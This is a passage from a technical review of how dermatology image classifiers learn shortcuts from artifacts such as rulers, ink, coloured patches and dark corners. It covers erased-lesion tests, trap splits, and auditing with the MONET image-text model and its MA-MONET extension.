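Rieger and colleagues found the patches with a simple program that divided each image into regions of similar colour and picked out those whose average colour was far from typical white skin. This takes little computation, but a rule built around light skin might well mistake darker skin for a patch. A newer method, *S²COPE* (2026), uses a model to describe the images in words. The model produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" without being given any information about patches. Filtering by these descriptions found 83.4% of the images with artifacts,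 and 95.5% of the images it picked out contained one.

Patches are far less common in ISIC 2019, where Pahde counted 184 images with them. The detector labels seem inconsistent with that count. Even if patches never appeared beside a melanoma, they would have to be in at least 6% of the images, or more than 1,200, to produce a correlation of −0.14, assuming yes-or-no labels. The detector may have counted other objects as patches, or Pahde may have counted only some of them.

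### Why the ties differ between hospitals

The same artifact can be associated with different diagnoses at different hospitals, or with none, because hospitals use different cameras, measure different lesions and see different patients. The atlas images, for example, contain no gel borders or patches, so a network trained on them could not learn either as a shortcut. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* reports that dark areas can also depend on the body site, appearing when a dermatoscope that does not touch the skin photographs a curved surface such as an ear. An association can also reverse, as it does for redness between the Vienna and Barcelona images, which a later section covers.

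Combining images from two hospitals can also create an association between an artifact and a diagnosis that exists at neither hospital. In another invented example, hospitals A and B each photograph 1,000 lesions. Melanomas make up 10% of the lesions at A and 50% at B. Hospital A puts a ruler beside 10% of its lesions and hospital B beside 50%, whatever the diagnosis. Within each hospital the odds ratio is 1. In the combined collection, 260 of 600 melanomas have a ruler (43%), against 340 of 1,400 benign lesions (24%), for an odds ratio of 2.4. This happens because a lesion with a ruler is more likely to come from hospital B, where melanomas are more common.

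Something similar may explain why Mikołajczyk and colleagues found such a large difference in dark frames between malignant and benign images. Their pool of 37,648 images exactly equals the 33,126 images of ISIC 2020 plus the 4,522 melanomas of ISIC 2019, so they seem to have taken only melanomas from the 2019 set. If so, every benign image in the pool came from ISIC 2020, while 89% of the malignant ones came from ISIC 2019, where Wegley and colleagues found dark borders on more than a third of images. Much of the odds ratio of 5.5 could then reflect differences between the two collections. A network trained on this pool could still use the frames, but their association with malignancy would disappear at any single hospital. Counting artifacts separately for each source would show whether the association comes from the collections or the diagnoses, but none of these published tables does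 so.

### What the counts cannot establish

A correlation between an artifact and a diagnosis lets a network learn a shortcut, but it does not show that the network relies on that shortcut. Bissoto and colleagues found only modest correlations between the seven artifacts they labelled and malignancy. They suggested that networks could still be biased by combining many weak clues or, more likely in their view, by using differences in equipment and procedure that people cannot see. Even careful labelling of visible artifacts would miss these differences. Bissoto and colleagues also used their labels to build trap splits, which a later section describes.

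A lower test score on images without patches does not prove that a network uses patches as a shortcut. Rieger and colleagues' ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.93 on all test images and 0.87 on those without patches. A network that they trained only on images without patches scored 0.93 and 0.88. It had no opportunity to learn that patches mean "benign", so the gap must have another cause, probably that the children's moles in the images with patches are easy to recognise as harmless.

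The direction of an association between an artifact and a diagnosis may not predict how a network responds to the artifact. Mikołajczyk and colleagues trained a network on real images, then pasted five different rulers onto its test images. Rulers were more common beside malignant lesions in their labelled sample, so a network that had learned this association should have classified more lesions as malignant. Instead, adding a ruler switched an average of 76 images from malignant to benign and only 5 from benign to malignant. The pasted rulers may have hidden part of some lesions, or the network may have learned something about these ruler designs that the overall count does not capture.

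Public datasets give classifiers the opportunity to use patches as a shortcut, and classifiers do rely on them. *S²COPE* reports that when a patch was inserted into malignant images its classifier had previously got right, the classifier got 74.9% of them wrong.

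## Erased lesions and trap splits: tests that make a shortcut cost accuracy

Counting artifacts shows which shortcuts a classifier could learn from a dataset, and photographing a lesion with and without ink shows how a trained classifier responds to ink. Researchers can use two stress tests to study shortcuts more broadly. In an erased-lesion test, they remove the lesion from every image and measure how well a network can still predict the diagnosis. In a trap split, they divide the images so that an artifact is associated with melanoma in training and with benign lesions in testing, which lowers the accuracy of a network that relies on the artifact.

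Neither test requires access to a network's internals, but both require training new networks. They therefore audit a dataset or a training method, and nobody outside the company could run them on a closed commercial product like the one the Heidelberg team tested.

### Training on images without the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, worked with 2,594 dermoscopic images from the ISIC 2018 challenge. They made four versions of each image, with less of what a dermatologist looks at in each:

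1. The whole image, unchanged.
2. The image with every pixel inside the lesion turned black. This removes the lesion's colours and structures but leaves its outline, and an irregular outline is a sign of melanoma.
3. The image with a black rectangle over the lesion. This hides the outline, but the rectangle still shows roughly how large the lesion is.
4. The image with a rectangle of at least 250 by 250 pixels, in a picture of 299 by 299. This covers about 70% of the picture and leaves a rim of skin with whatever artifacts lie in it.

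The team trained a separate Inceptionv4, a convolutional network, on each version and tested it on images altered in the same way. They first trained on 70% of the ISIC images and tested on the other 30%, then trained on all the ISIC images and tested on 872 from the *Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy*. They ran everything ten times, and the averages below come from their 2020 paper.

| Version of the images | AUROC, tested on ISIC | AUROC, tested on the atlas |
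|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Rectangle over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 |

When the team trained and tested the network on entirely black images, the AUROC was 0.50, as expected from chance, so the other scores come from something in the images.

They also compared their results with those of 157 German dermatologists, who had reached an AUROC of 0.67 on 100 other ISIC images. A network that never saw a lesion scored higher. The comparison is weak because the doctors judged different images, and the atlas in particular has many textbook cases. A seven-point checklist that doctors use to score suspicious moles reaches 0.917 on the atlas.

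The team also tried adding medical information instead of removing it. They supplemented the whole images with maps of five structures that dermatologists look for, such as the pigment network, but the AUROC did not improve. A network that received only the maps did worse than one that received only healthy skin. One reason may be that the maps are less detailed than the atlas's descriptions of the same kind of structure.

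### What accuracy without a lesion proves

An AUROC of 0.711 shows that the rim of these images contains information about the diagnosis and that a network can learn it. This is a correlation in the data, the first of the four claims about a ruler. It does not show that a network trained on whole images relies on the rim, because that network can also see the lesion, which may be better evidence. The network in this experiment never saw a lesion and had only background to use, so *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) overstates the result when it cites the experiment as the extreme case of classifiers exploiting the background.

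The scores also do not measure how much of an ordinary classifier's skill comes from the rim. The AUROC was 0.363 above chance with whole images and 0.211 above chance with rims alone, but the ratio of the two, 58%, is not the rim's share. The lesion and the rim may carry much of the same information, and a network that has both could get all of that shared information from the lesion.

The information in the rim need not come from artifacts either. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues repeated the four stages after replacing everything outside the lesion with the pixel-by-pixel average of the training images. With the largest rectangle, the images should then have differed only in the rectangle's position and, for lesions too big for 250 pixels, its size. The network still reached 0.598 on ISIC and 0.641 on the atlas. With the smaller rectangle, whose size follows the lesion's, it reached 0.670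 and 0.672. Part of the result therefore comes from the lesion's size and position, which the rectangles did not fully hide. Melanomas tend to be larger than moles, but a lesion's size in the picture is an unreliable clue because these collections have no common scale.

Healthy skin around a lesion may also be real evidence. The 2019 paper called this unlikely because none of the standard checklists uses the skin at the edge of the picture. The team was less sure in later work. *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023) gives actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, as a diagnosis where the surrounding skin is informative.

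The network scored about the same on the atlas as on ISIC with the largest rectangle. The team suspected that the two collections share a bias, but real medical evidence in the skin could also explain the similar scores, since it would carry over between collections. The atlas has no patches or gel borders, so neither can explain the network's score there.

### Building a trap split

Because shortcuts still work on test images from the same source, an ordinary test set can make a network that ignores rulers look worse than one that uses them. Bissoto and colleagues designed the trap split to penalise reliance on artifacts instead. It alters no pixels, unlike the pasted-ruler experiments, and only changes which images go into training and which into testing. The construction has four steps:

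1. Label every image as melanoma or benign and for each of the team's seven artifacts.
2. Run an optimisation program, or solver, that searches for a division with strong ties between artifacts and diagnosis in training and opposite ties in testing. It tends, for example, to send melanomas with dark corners to the training set and benign lesions with dark corners to the test set. It has to balance all seven artifacts at once, because one image may show hair, a ruler and a dark corner.
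3. Set aside some of the training images for validation, which means choosing the best version of the network during training. These images have the same ties as the rest of the training set, so a network that relies on artifacts also scores well on them.
4. Train the network as usual and test it on the trap test set.

The 2022 version, which Bissoto and colleagues built from 20,602 ISIC 2019 images, added a control for the strength of the bias. This is a factor *b* between 0 and 1. Each image follows the solver's division with probability *b* and otherwise goes to one set or the other at random. With 30% of the images reserved for testing, the chance that an image ends up on the training side is

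*P* = *b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × 0.7,

where *s* is 1 if the solver chose training for that image and 0 if it chose testing.

Suppose a collection has 200 melanomas and 200 benign lesions with dark corners, and the solver sends all of these melanomas but only 40 of the benign lesions to training. At *b* = 0, the training set gets 140 of each, so dark corners don't help predict the diagnosis. At *b* = 0.5, the training set gets about 170 melanomas and 90 benign lesions, and the test set gets about 30 and 110. At *b* = 1, the training set gets 200 melanomas and 40 benign lesions, and the test set gets the other 160 benign lesions but no melanomas with dark corners.

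The real splits are less extreme. The table gives the correlation of each artifact with melanoma.

| Artifact | Training, *b* = 0 | Training, *b* = 1 | Test, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.119 | 0.360 | −0.438 |
| Ruler | 0.142 | 0.352 | −0.335 |
| Gel border | 0.000 | 0.178 | −0.350 |
| Ink | 0.023 | 0.096 | −0.113 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| Patches | −0.138 | −0.062 | −0.319 |
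| Hair | −0.104 | −0.282 | 0.296 |

The trap works for five of the seven artifacts. The association between gel bubbles and diagnosis barely changes from training to testing. Patches accompany benign lesions in both sets, and more strongly in testing, so a network that relied on them would do better on this test. The solver probably couldn't avoid this, because reversing the association requires melanomas with patches, and Rieger and colleagues found none in their ISIC images. A good score on the trap is evidence that a network doesn't rely on dark corners, rulers, hair or gel borders, but it provides weaker evidence about ink and none about patches.

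### How far ordinary training falls

In the 2020 experiments, networks trained in the ordinary way at full bias did very well on the training and validation images but very badly on the trap test. The table gives their AUROC on the trap test and on the atlas's dermoscopic and clinical images. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers. A dash means that the paper plots the result without printing a number.

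| Network | Images | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ISIC 2018 | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Inceptionv4 | ISIC 2018 | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| ResNet-50 | ISIC 2019 | 0.58 | – | – |

Inceptionv4 had reached 0.863 on random divisions of the same 2,594 images, so its score was about 0.34 lower on the trap split, although its training was not identical in the two experiments. ResNet-18 scored below 0.5, the level expected from random guessing, which means that it ranked melanomas below benign lesions more often than above them. A network that had learned only lesion features, however poorly, should not fall below chance, so this is good evidence that ResNet-18 relied on the artifacts or on something correlated with them.

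The choice of network therefore makes a difference of about 0.08 on identical images, but the larger network is not necessarily safer everywhere. Inceptionv4 did better than ResNet-18 on the atlas's dermoscopic images and slightly worse on its clinical ones. ResNet-50's higher score is hard to interpret because its image collection was also about eight times as large.

AUROC declines gradually as the bias *b* rises from 0 to 1. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, found that it follows a straight line on the logit scale, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If a network went from 0.86 to 0.58 along such a line, it would score about 0.74 at the halfway point. There is no threshold below which the bias has no effect. On validation images, however, where the artifacts still predict the diagnosis, AUROC rises with the bias.

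Ordinary training even has an advantage when the bias is weak. *EPVT* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and weighs each one against the others, on six trap splits. Ordinary training beat the paper's own method, which learns separately from images with different artifacts, at *b* = 0 and *b* = 0.3, but then dropped sharply and was 0.094 behind at *b* = 1. *Prompt-driven Latent Domain Generalization for Medical Image Classification* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that needs no artifact labels. Ordinary training again led at *b* = 0 and *b* = 0.3 and was 0.061 behind at *b* = 1.

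The order changes at about that point because the artifacts' correlations with melanoma in the test set change sign there. The published correlation falls from 0.135 at *b* = 0 to −0.129 at *b* = 0.5 for dark corners, and from 0.162 to −0.074 for rulers. Linear interpolation puts the zero point at about 0.26 for dark corners and 0.34 for rulers, with hair in between. The shortcuts therefore help on the test set up to a factor of roughly 0.3 and hurt above it.

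### Whether the trap exaggerates

No hospital is likely to have dark corners, rulers, gel borders and hair all reversed at once, so a trap score poorly predicts how a classifier would perform in a clinic. In the 2020 results, Inceptionv4 trained on the trap set scored 0.526 on the trap test but 0.785 on the atlas's dermoscopic images. The same kind of network had scored 0.835 on the atlas after ordinary training on all the ISIC images. The score on outside images was therefore about 0.05 lower after training on the heavily skewed set, and some of that drop may come from having fewer images to learn from. The 2022 paper reports the same pattern on four external collections, where the AUROC changed much less with the bias than it did on the trap test.

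An experiment with coloured squares helps to explain this gap. In their 2023 study of small shifts, Bissoto and colleagues put a square at the edge of every HAM10000 training image and correlated its colour with the diagnosis. At the weakest setting, 52% of melanomas had one colour and 48% had the other, with the proportions reversed for benign lesions. At the strongest setting, the split was 80 to 20. They tested the networks on images with the same correlation, a different correlation, squares in new colours, and no squares.

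The scores rose with the bias when the square colours were tied to the same diagnoses as in training and fell when the ties were different, even at the weak settings between 52% and 60%. When the squares were missing or had new colours, the scores stayed almost level. The networks had also learned about the lesions, and the squares misled them only when the familiar colours were present. A trap score near 0.5 therefore does not mean that a network has learned nothing about melanoma. In the 2022 work, the ordinary network's score at full bias rose from 0.58 to over 0.72 when the team covered the background of the test images with noise.

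This experiment exaggerates too, since every image had a square, while most real artifacts appear in a minority of images. Still, a correlation barely stronger than chance changed the predictions, which weakens the objection that only extreme correlations matter.

A stronger argument for the trap split is that it is mainly used to compare training methods. At *b* = 0, an ordinary random division, Yan and colleagues' results favour ordinary training. At *b* = 1 the order reverses, and the difference is large. Methods that perform equally well on a random division can differ widely in how much they depend on rulers and dark corners, and the trap split shows this difference. The section on corrections discusses whether the methods that do best on the trap split also do best at other hospitals. Bissoto and colleagues argue that methods should also do well at intermediate values of *b*, because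 biases in real clinics may not be so exaggerated.

A trap score is also more uncertain than its small spread between runs suggests. The artifact labels for ISIC 2019 came from detectors, which make mistakes. The training and test images change with *b*, so the test set may become harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts. Sorting images by dark corners and rulers probably also sorts them by camera and hospital. A low score therefore shows that the network relies on something the solver shifted between the training and test sets, but not which artifact.

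### Later tests that shift one thing at a time

Some newer tests skew the training set but don't reverse its correlations in the test set. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) varied patients' sex and age instead of artifacts. They cleaned the ISIC archive, which left 35,884 lesions, and used linear programming, a method for optimizing under constraints, to select training sets with exact proportions of men and women or of age groups. They tested every network on the same balanced mix of patients.

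A balanced test set shows whether a gap between groups follows the training proportions. The gap between men and women mostly did. Networks did better for men when men were the majority in training, and adding men to a mostly female training set improved the results for men. The youngest patients got the best results whatever the training mix, so unequal numbers cannot be the whole cause of the age gap, and older skin may be harder to classify. The patterns changed again on smartphone photographs from Brazil and on Derm7pt, where the camera and the population were also different.

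Attia and Mukherjee trained a network on HAM10000 and took 342 test images, half of them melanomas. They placed each unchanged lesion on synthetic skin of another tone and checked whether the network's answer changed. This is closer to the Heidelberg ink test than to the erased-lesion tests, because the network trains on whole images and the test varies only the background. Retraining on images with swapped skin cut the background-driven errors nearly fourfold, so the original network had relied considerably on the background.

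They also tested on 100 real ISIC images of darker skin, 50 of them melanomas. These images avoid the artificial look of the swapped ones, but they differ from HAM10000 in more than skin tone, and with so few, a single lesion changes the accuracy by a percentage point. If the program outlines the lesion badly or leaves a visible seam in a swapped image, the network's answer may change because of the editing and not because of the skin.

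## Scoring images for named concepts with an image-text model

A trap split needs every image labeled for each artifact, and those labels came from people or from detectors trained on people's labels. An image-text model can replace much of this labeling. It is trained on captioned images to score how well an image matches a piece of text, so an auditor can enter "purple pen" and get a purple-pen score for every image in a collection. The auditor can then compare the scores of malignant and benign images, or of images that a classifier gets right and those it gets wrong.

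A team at the University of Washington and Stanford University built MONET (medical concept retriever) for this purpose and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. In the University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), lead author Chanwoo Kim contrasts it with the usual large medical models, which researchers train mainly to diagnose well.

### How MONET learned to match pictures with text

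The team started from CLIP, a general image-text model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. They trained it further on 105,550 dermatology pictures with descriptions, 50,265 from research articles and 55,285 from 55 medical textbooks. The article pictures came from a search that found 496,510 articles with about 3.2 million figures, many of them graphs, microscope slides or X-rays. A program grouped similar figures into clusters, and the team looked at 50 from each cluster and discarded the clusters that did not show skin. The textbooks were PDF files, which do not record which caption belongs to which picture, so another program matched each picture to the nearest text that looked like a caption, and some pictures probably got the wrong one.

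MONET consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of 768 numbers, and the other does the same for a text. The cosine similarity of two such lists measures how closely they point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Training raises the similarity between each picture and its own text and lowers its similarity to the other texts. This is the contrastive objective. For a batch of *n* pairs, write *sᵢⱼ* for the similarity between picture *i* and text *j*. The penalty for picture *i* is

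−log [ exp(*sᵢᵢ*/λ) / Σⱼ exp(*sᵢⱼ*/λ) ].

This is the cross-entropy that ordinary classifiers use, with the *n* texts in place of the diagnoses. The fraction is the probability the model gives the right text. The temperature λ, which is also learned in training, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect that probability. A second penalty does the same for each text against all the pictures, and the objective averages the two. The team got the best results with batches of 512 pairs, in which each picture has one right text and 511 wrong ones.

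MONET learned concepts from image captions rather than a predefined list. It can recognise "ulcer", for example, because captions mention ulcers beside pictures of them. Medical captions mention disease much more often than pen marks or gel, so MONET's ability to recognise artifacts may come largely from CLIP's earlier training on web pictures.

### From a prompt to a score

To score an image for a concept, the auditor writes a concept prompt, such as "This is dermoscopy of purple pen", and a reference prompt, which is the same sentence with the concept left out. If *a* is the image's similarity to the concept prompt and *r* its similarity to the reference prompt, the concept presence score is

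*p* = exp(*a*/λ) / (exp(*a*/λ) + exp(*r*/λ)).

The score lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when the image matches both prompts equally well. The reference prompt cancels the effect of the sentence around the concept term. The team also averaged over several wordings, such as "dermatoscopy" and "dermoscopy", and over several terms for the same concept.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and an image has a similarity of 0.25 to the concept prompt and 0.23 to the reference prompt. The difference of 0.02, divided by λ, is 2, so the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. If the similarity to the concept prompt were 0.22, the score would be 0.27. Small changes in similarity can therefore change the score a lot. The scores have not been adjusted to match real frequencies, so a score of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of such images show purple ink.

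MONET also scores only the central square of an image. The code in the team's public repository, suinleelab's *MONET*, shrinks the image until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then crops the longer side to match. A 4:3 landscape photograph loses an eighth of its width on each side, where many rulers, ink marks and dark corners appear. If the audited classifier takes the full width as input, MONET can miss an artifact that the classifier uses.

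### How well the scores match dermatologists' labels

The team compared MONET's scores with dermatologists' labels in SkinCon, a set of images from Fitzpatrick17k and DDI labelled for 48 clinical concepts. They kept the 21 concepts with at least 30 positive examples and tested on 1,645 images. These figures come from the team's preprint.

| Method | Mean AUROC over 21 concepts | Concepts with AUROC above 0.7 |
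|---|---|---|
| MONET | 0.766 | 19 |
| CLIP without dermatology training | 0.692 | 9 |
| ResNet-50 trained on the SkinCon labels | 0.692 | 11 |

MONET's AUROC is high enough for comparing large groups of images but too low for labelling individual ones. The ResNet-50 was also a weak competitor, because it had only about 1,050 training images left after the team set aside others for testing and validation, and for the rarest concepts perhaps 20 of those were positive. The repository's description of MONET as competitive with supervised models therefore fits the evidence better than the claim in the preprint's abstract that MONET outperforms them.

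The team checked MONET against labels on clinical photographs, after removing Fitzpatrick17k images that showed clothing, fingers or similar distractions, but its later audits used dermoscopic images with many artifacts. MONET's accuracy was consistent across skin tones on the clinical photographs. The team could not repeat that comparison on dermoscopic images because no public collection had enough variety of skin tone.

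### Whether MONET finds ink, stickers and borders

SkinCon has no artifact labels, so the check on artifacts was much looser. The team ranked the ISIC images by score for purple pen, orange sticker, nail, hair and dermoscopic border, and displayed the 30 highest-scoring images for each. They reported that these images matched the prompts. Two dermatologists had also confirmed that the top images for erythema, or skin redness, were red.

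The top 30 images show that MONET can find clear examples, but not how many it misses. By Wegley and colleagues' later counts, MONET could rank 30 inked images at the top and still give low scores to hundreds of other inked images. Bissoto and colleagues had already labeled hair, ink and dark corners by hand, so an AUROC could have been computed for these artifacts.

### Which concepts go with malignancy in the ISIC archive

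The team's method for comparing two sets of images is concept differential analysis. It averages the 768 numbers over the malignant images and over the benign images, after scaling every image's list to the same length, and subtracts the second average from the first. The dot product of this difference with a concept prompt's numbers, also scaled to that length, gives the concept's score. Because averages and dot products are linear, the result is simply

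mean similarity to the prompt among malignant images − mean similarity among benign images.

A positive score means that the concept goes with malignancy.

This calculation can rank a rare but reliable shortcut low, because it favours features that change many images over features that change a few images a lot. Suppose purple ink appears on 4% of malignant and 1% of benign images, an odds ratio of about 4, and raises an image's similarity to "purple ink" by 0.10. Its score is (0.04 − 0.01) × 0.10 = 0.003. Suppose a pink tint appears on 60% of malignant and 40% of benign images, an odds ratio of 2.25, and raises similarity by 0.03. Its score is (0.60 − 0.40) × 0.03 = 0.006, twice as high, although ink is the better clue when it is present.

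The team ran the analysis on 10,091 malignant and 61,151 benign ISIC images. They tested the 48 SkinCon concepts and eight features they counted as artifacts: red coloration, pinkish coloration, purple ink, nails, hair, orange stickers, gel and the dermoscopic border. They did not test rulers, although hand counts link them with malignancy.

| Rank | Most strongly malignant | Most strongly benign |
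|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ulcer | Orange sticker |
| 2 | Erosion | Hypopigmentation |
| 3 | Warty | Salmon colour |
| 4 | Pinkish coloration | Xerosis (dry skin) |
| 5 | Blue coloration | Hyperpigmentation |

Orange stickers ranked first on the benign side, which agrees with the hand counts of coloured patches from the study of children's moles. MONET found them from a typed phrase, without a labelled example. Purple ink, hair and the dermoscopic border did not reach the top five on either side. The ink result is unsurprising, since the detector labels had also shown almost no association between ink and melanoma. The border's absence is more puzzling because hand counts link dark frames with malignancy, but the central crop removes part of the border and the ranking compares it with 55 other concepts.

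Some results make it unclear whether the scores measure the named concepts. Hypopigmentation and hyperpigmentation are opposites, yet both were associated with benign lesions. Benign images may include more of both extremes, or the text network may represent the two words so similarly that the scores respond mainly to "pigmentation". Salmon and pink are similar colours, but salmon was associated with benign lesions and pink with malignant ones. Salmon is a pinkish orange, so its score may partly reflect the stickers.

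The pooled ranking also mixes hospitals. The Barcelona images from the 2019 challenge make up 60% of the malignant images in this analysis but 10% of the benign ones, so any feature typical of Barcelona's photographs counts towards "malignant".

### Redness in Vienna and Barcelona

The team then ran the analysis separately on the two largest groups of ISIC images, from the Medical University of Vienna and the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. The concept that differed most was redness, which was associated with malignancy in Barcelona and with benign lesions in Vienna. A network that learned this association at one hospital would apply it wrongly at the other.

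The team also looked at the 500 and the 1,000 reddest images from each hospital. Most of those from Vienna were benign, and most of those from Barcelona were malignant. The Vienna result adds little, because 82% of all the Vienna images are benign and a random 500 would also be mostly benign. The differential scores are better evidence because they compare averages within each hospital, so they don't depend on how many malignant images it has.

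Redness can come from a camera, a lamp or the hand correction of colours in Vienna, but it can also come from blood vessels and inflammation, so it may not be an artifact. Practical Dermatology's *Multimodal "Toolkit" Enhances AI Detection of Skin Lesions* reports that in MILK10k, a newer ISIC collection, erythema (redness) scores were highest in inflammatory lesions and basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer. If these carcinomas make up a larger share of malignant images in Barcelona than in Vienna, redness would go with malignancy in Barcelona for a medical reason. The reversal would then reflect a different mix of diseases, and removing the colour could make a classifier worse.

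### Searching for the concepts behind a classifier's errors

MONET's scores can also help to audit a finished classifier. The team's method for this, MA-MONET (model auditing with MONET), has four steps:

1. Sort the test images into clusters that look alike. A separate network, trained on everyday photographs, supplies the features for the sorting.
2. Calculate the classifier's accuracy in each cluster, and mark a cluster as weak if its accuracy is below the overall accuracy.
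3. Pair each weak cluster with the most similar cluster among those that beat the overall accuracy.
4. Run concept differential analysis on the pair, drop concepts whose presence score in the weak cluster is below 0.5, and rank the rest by how much more they appear in the weak cluster.

If two clusters look alike but the classifier fails on only one, the concepts that distinguish them are candidate causes of the failure. Comparing each cluster the classifier fails on with a similar one keeps the list of candidates short, because a comparison with all the other images would turn up many differences unrelated to the errors.

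MA-MONET needs only the classifier's outputs, so an outsider could run it on a closed commercial product. It can return only concepts from its list. If a classifier fails because of rulers and "ruler" is not on the list, the method will return a different concept. It also looks only for errors, so it will not flag a shortcut that still works on the test images.

### The planted-correlation benchmark

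To test MA-MONET, the team trained classifiers on data with a known flaw. Each training set had 500 malignant clinical images that showed a chosen concept and 500 benign ones that did not. In the test set, the benign images showed the concept and the malignant ones did not. The team repeated this 20 times for each of five clinical concepts (crust, hyperpigmentation, plaque, erythema and papule), for 100 settings in total. The classifiers' mean AUROC was 0.779 on validation images and 0.458 on the reversed test images, so they had relied on the chosen concept or on something correlated with it.

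About 20 of the 40 test clusters in each setting were weak. The team counted a setting as a success if a correct concept appeared near the top of the list for at least one weak cluster. They accepted concepts that accidentally accompanied the planted one, such as plaques with papules, so on average two concepts counted as correct. They also ran the method with CLIP's scores in place of MONET's. The last column of the table gives the calculated success rate for random lists, assuming 20 weak clusters that each draw independently from the 48 SkinCon concepts, two of them correct.

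| Concepts listed per cluster | MONET | CLIP | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 59% | 27% | 57% |
| Top 2 | 80% | 52% | 82% |
| Top 3 | 89% | 66% | 93% |

A random list of three concepts has a 12% chance of including a correct one, but across 20 clusters the chance that at least one list does is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. MONET's 89% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The true chance level may well be lower, since clusters that fail for the same reason should get similar lists, making the guesses less independent. Even so, the benchmark cannot show that the top concept for a given cluster is usually correct. A stricter test would count the weak clusters whose lists include the planted concept.

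MONET clearly beat CLIP on the same clusters, which suggests that the dermatology training helped. But this rule gives more chances to a model whose lists vary more from cluster to cluster, so part of MONET's advantage might come from that variety. The planted concepts were all signs of disease on clinical photographs, and the benchmark did not include ink, stickers or borders.

### Moving a classifier between two hospitals

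The team next trained networks on images from Vienna and tested them on images from Barcelona, and the other way round.

| | Trained on Vienna | Trained on Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant share of training images | 18% | 50% |
| AUROC at the training hospital | 0.885 | 0.844 |
| AUROC at the other hospital | 0.707 | 0.741 |

MA-MONET linked some of the errors to redness. The Vienna network failed on a cluster of Barcelona images that stood out for erythema, salmon colour, scar and similar concepts, and it classified 55 of the 74 malignant lesions there as benign. The Barcelona network did worst on a cluster of Vienna images that stood out for pinkish colour, erythema and redness, among others, and it classified 103 of the 197 benign lesions there as malignant. Both results fit the reversal, since red lesions were mostly benign in the Vienna network's training images and mostly malignant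 in the Barcelona network's.

Redness does not explain all the errors, since the Vienna network's worst cluster was distinguished by blue, black, grey, pigmented and flat-topped lesions. The direction of the errors may also have a simpler explanation. A network trained where 18% of lesions are malignant, as in Vienna, tends to give lower malignancy scores than one trained where half are, as in Barcelona. At a fixed threshold, the Vienna network will miss cancers in Barcelona and the Barcelona network will raise false alarms in Vienna, whatever the colour of the skin. The preprint describes choosing the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which would correct for this only if the team chose it on the new hospital's images.

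The share of malignant images cannot explain the falls in AUROC, though, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Redness could have made the ranking worse, and so could the cameras and the mix of diseases, which also differed between the hospitals.

### Why the concepts are only hypotheses

The team presented the concepts from MA-MONET as hypotheses about the errors and did not alter any images to confirm them. An auditor could test whether the Vienna network relies on redness by making the same Barcelona images more and less red and comparing the network's scores, as the Heidelberg team did for the same mole with and without ink. If the scores did not change, the network must have failed on the red cluster because of something else that accompanied redness.

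Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, using an example from chest X-rays. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs alone, and an auditor tests it at a hospital where a marker in the corner of the film usually accompanies pneumonia. The model's predictions will correlate with the marker, so an audit based on correlation will flag the marker as important, even though removing it would not change the predictions. Roxana Daneshjou co-authored both this paper and the MONET paper.

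They also trained a multimodal model on simple drawings, such as red and green rectangles, in which one feature had a correlation of −0.8 with the label. Then they audited it on drawings in which that feature was positively correlated with the label. An audit that used only CLIP scores and the model's outputs got the direction of the feature's effect right in 18% of 60 trials. Their method, which also uses the model's internal numbers, got it right in 92%. Both methods were almost always right about features whose correlation with the label stayed the same.

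The 18% result does not apply directly to MA-MONET, because the CLIP-only audit was a stand-in that looked for concepts that accompany the model's outputs, while MA-MONET looks for concepts that accompany the model's errors. MA-MONET works best when a shortcut reverses between training and testing, because the reversal causes errors. The result applies more closely to simpler audits that score images with MONET and correlate the scores with a classifier's answers.

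### Building a classifier from the scores

The team also used the scores to build classifiers whose reasoning can be inspected. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for a list of named concepts, then adds up the scores with fixed weights to reach a diagnosis. If "purple ink" were on the list, an auditor could read its weight directly.

Using 11 concepts that dermatologists chose, the model reached a mean AUROC of 0.892 for distinguishing melanomas from look-alikes and 0.805 for distinguishing malignant from benign lesions, both on clinical photographs. It outperformed every other method tested, including a ResNet-50 trained directly on the images, in 18 of 20 runs on the first task and 15 of 20 on the second. The weights for melanoma were mostly sensible. Concepts from the standard checklist, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, counted towards melanoma, and "regular" counted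 against it.

These readable weights are only as trustworthy as the concept scores. "Blue" counted towards melanoma, which a dermatologist would accept because melanomas can have a blue-white veil. But violet ink might also raise the "blue" score, and ink would then influence the diagnosis again while appearing as a medical concept. Janizek and colleagues found a similar error in concepts labelled by a CLIP model. The images that best matched "purpura/petechiae", which are small bleeds under the skin, showed blue or purple ink.

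### Later uses and rival models

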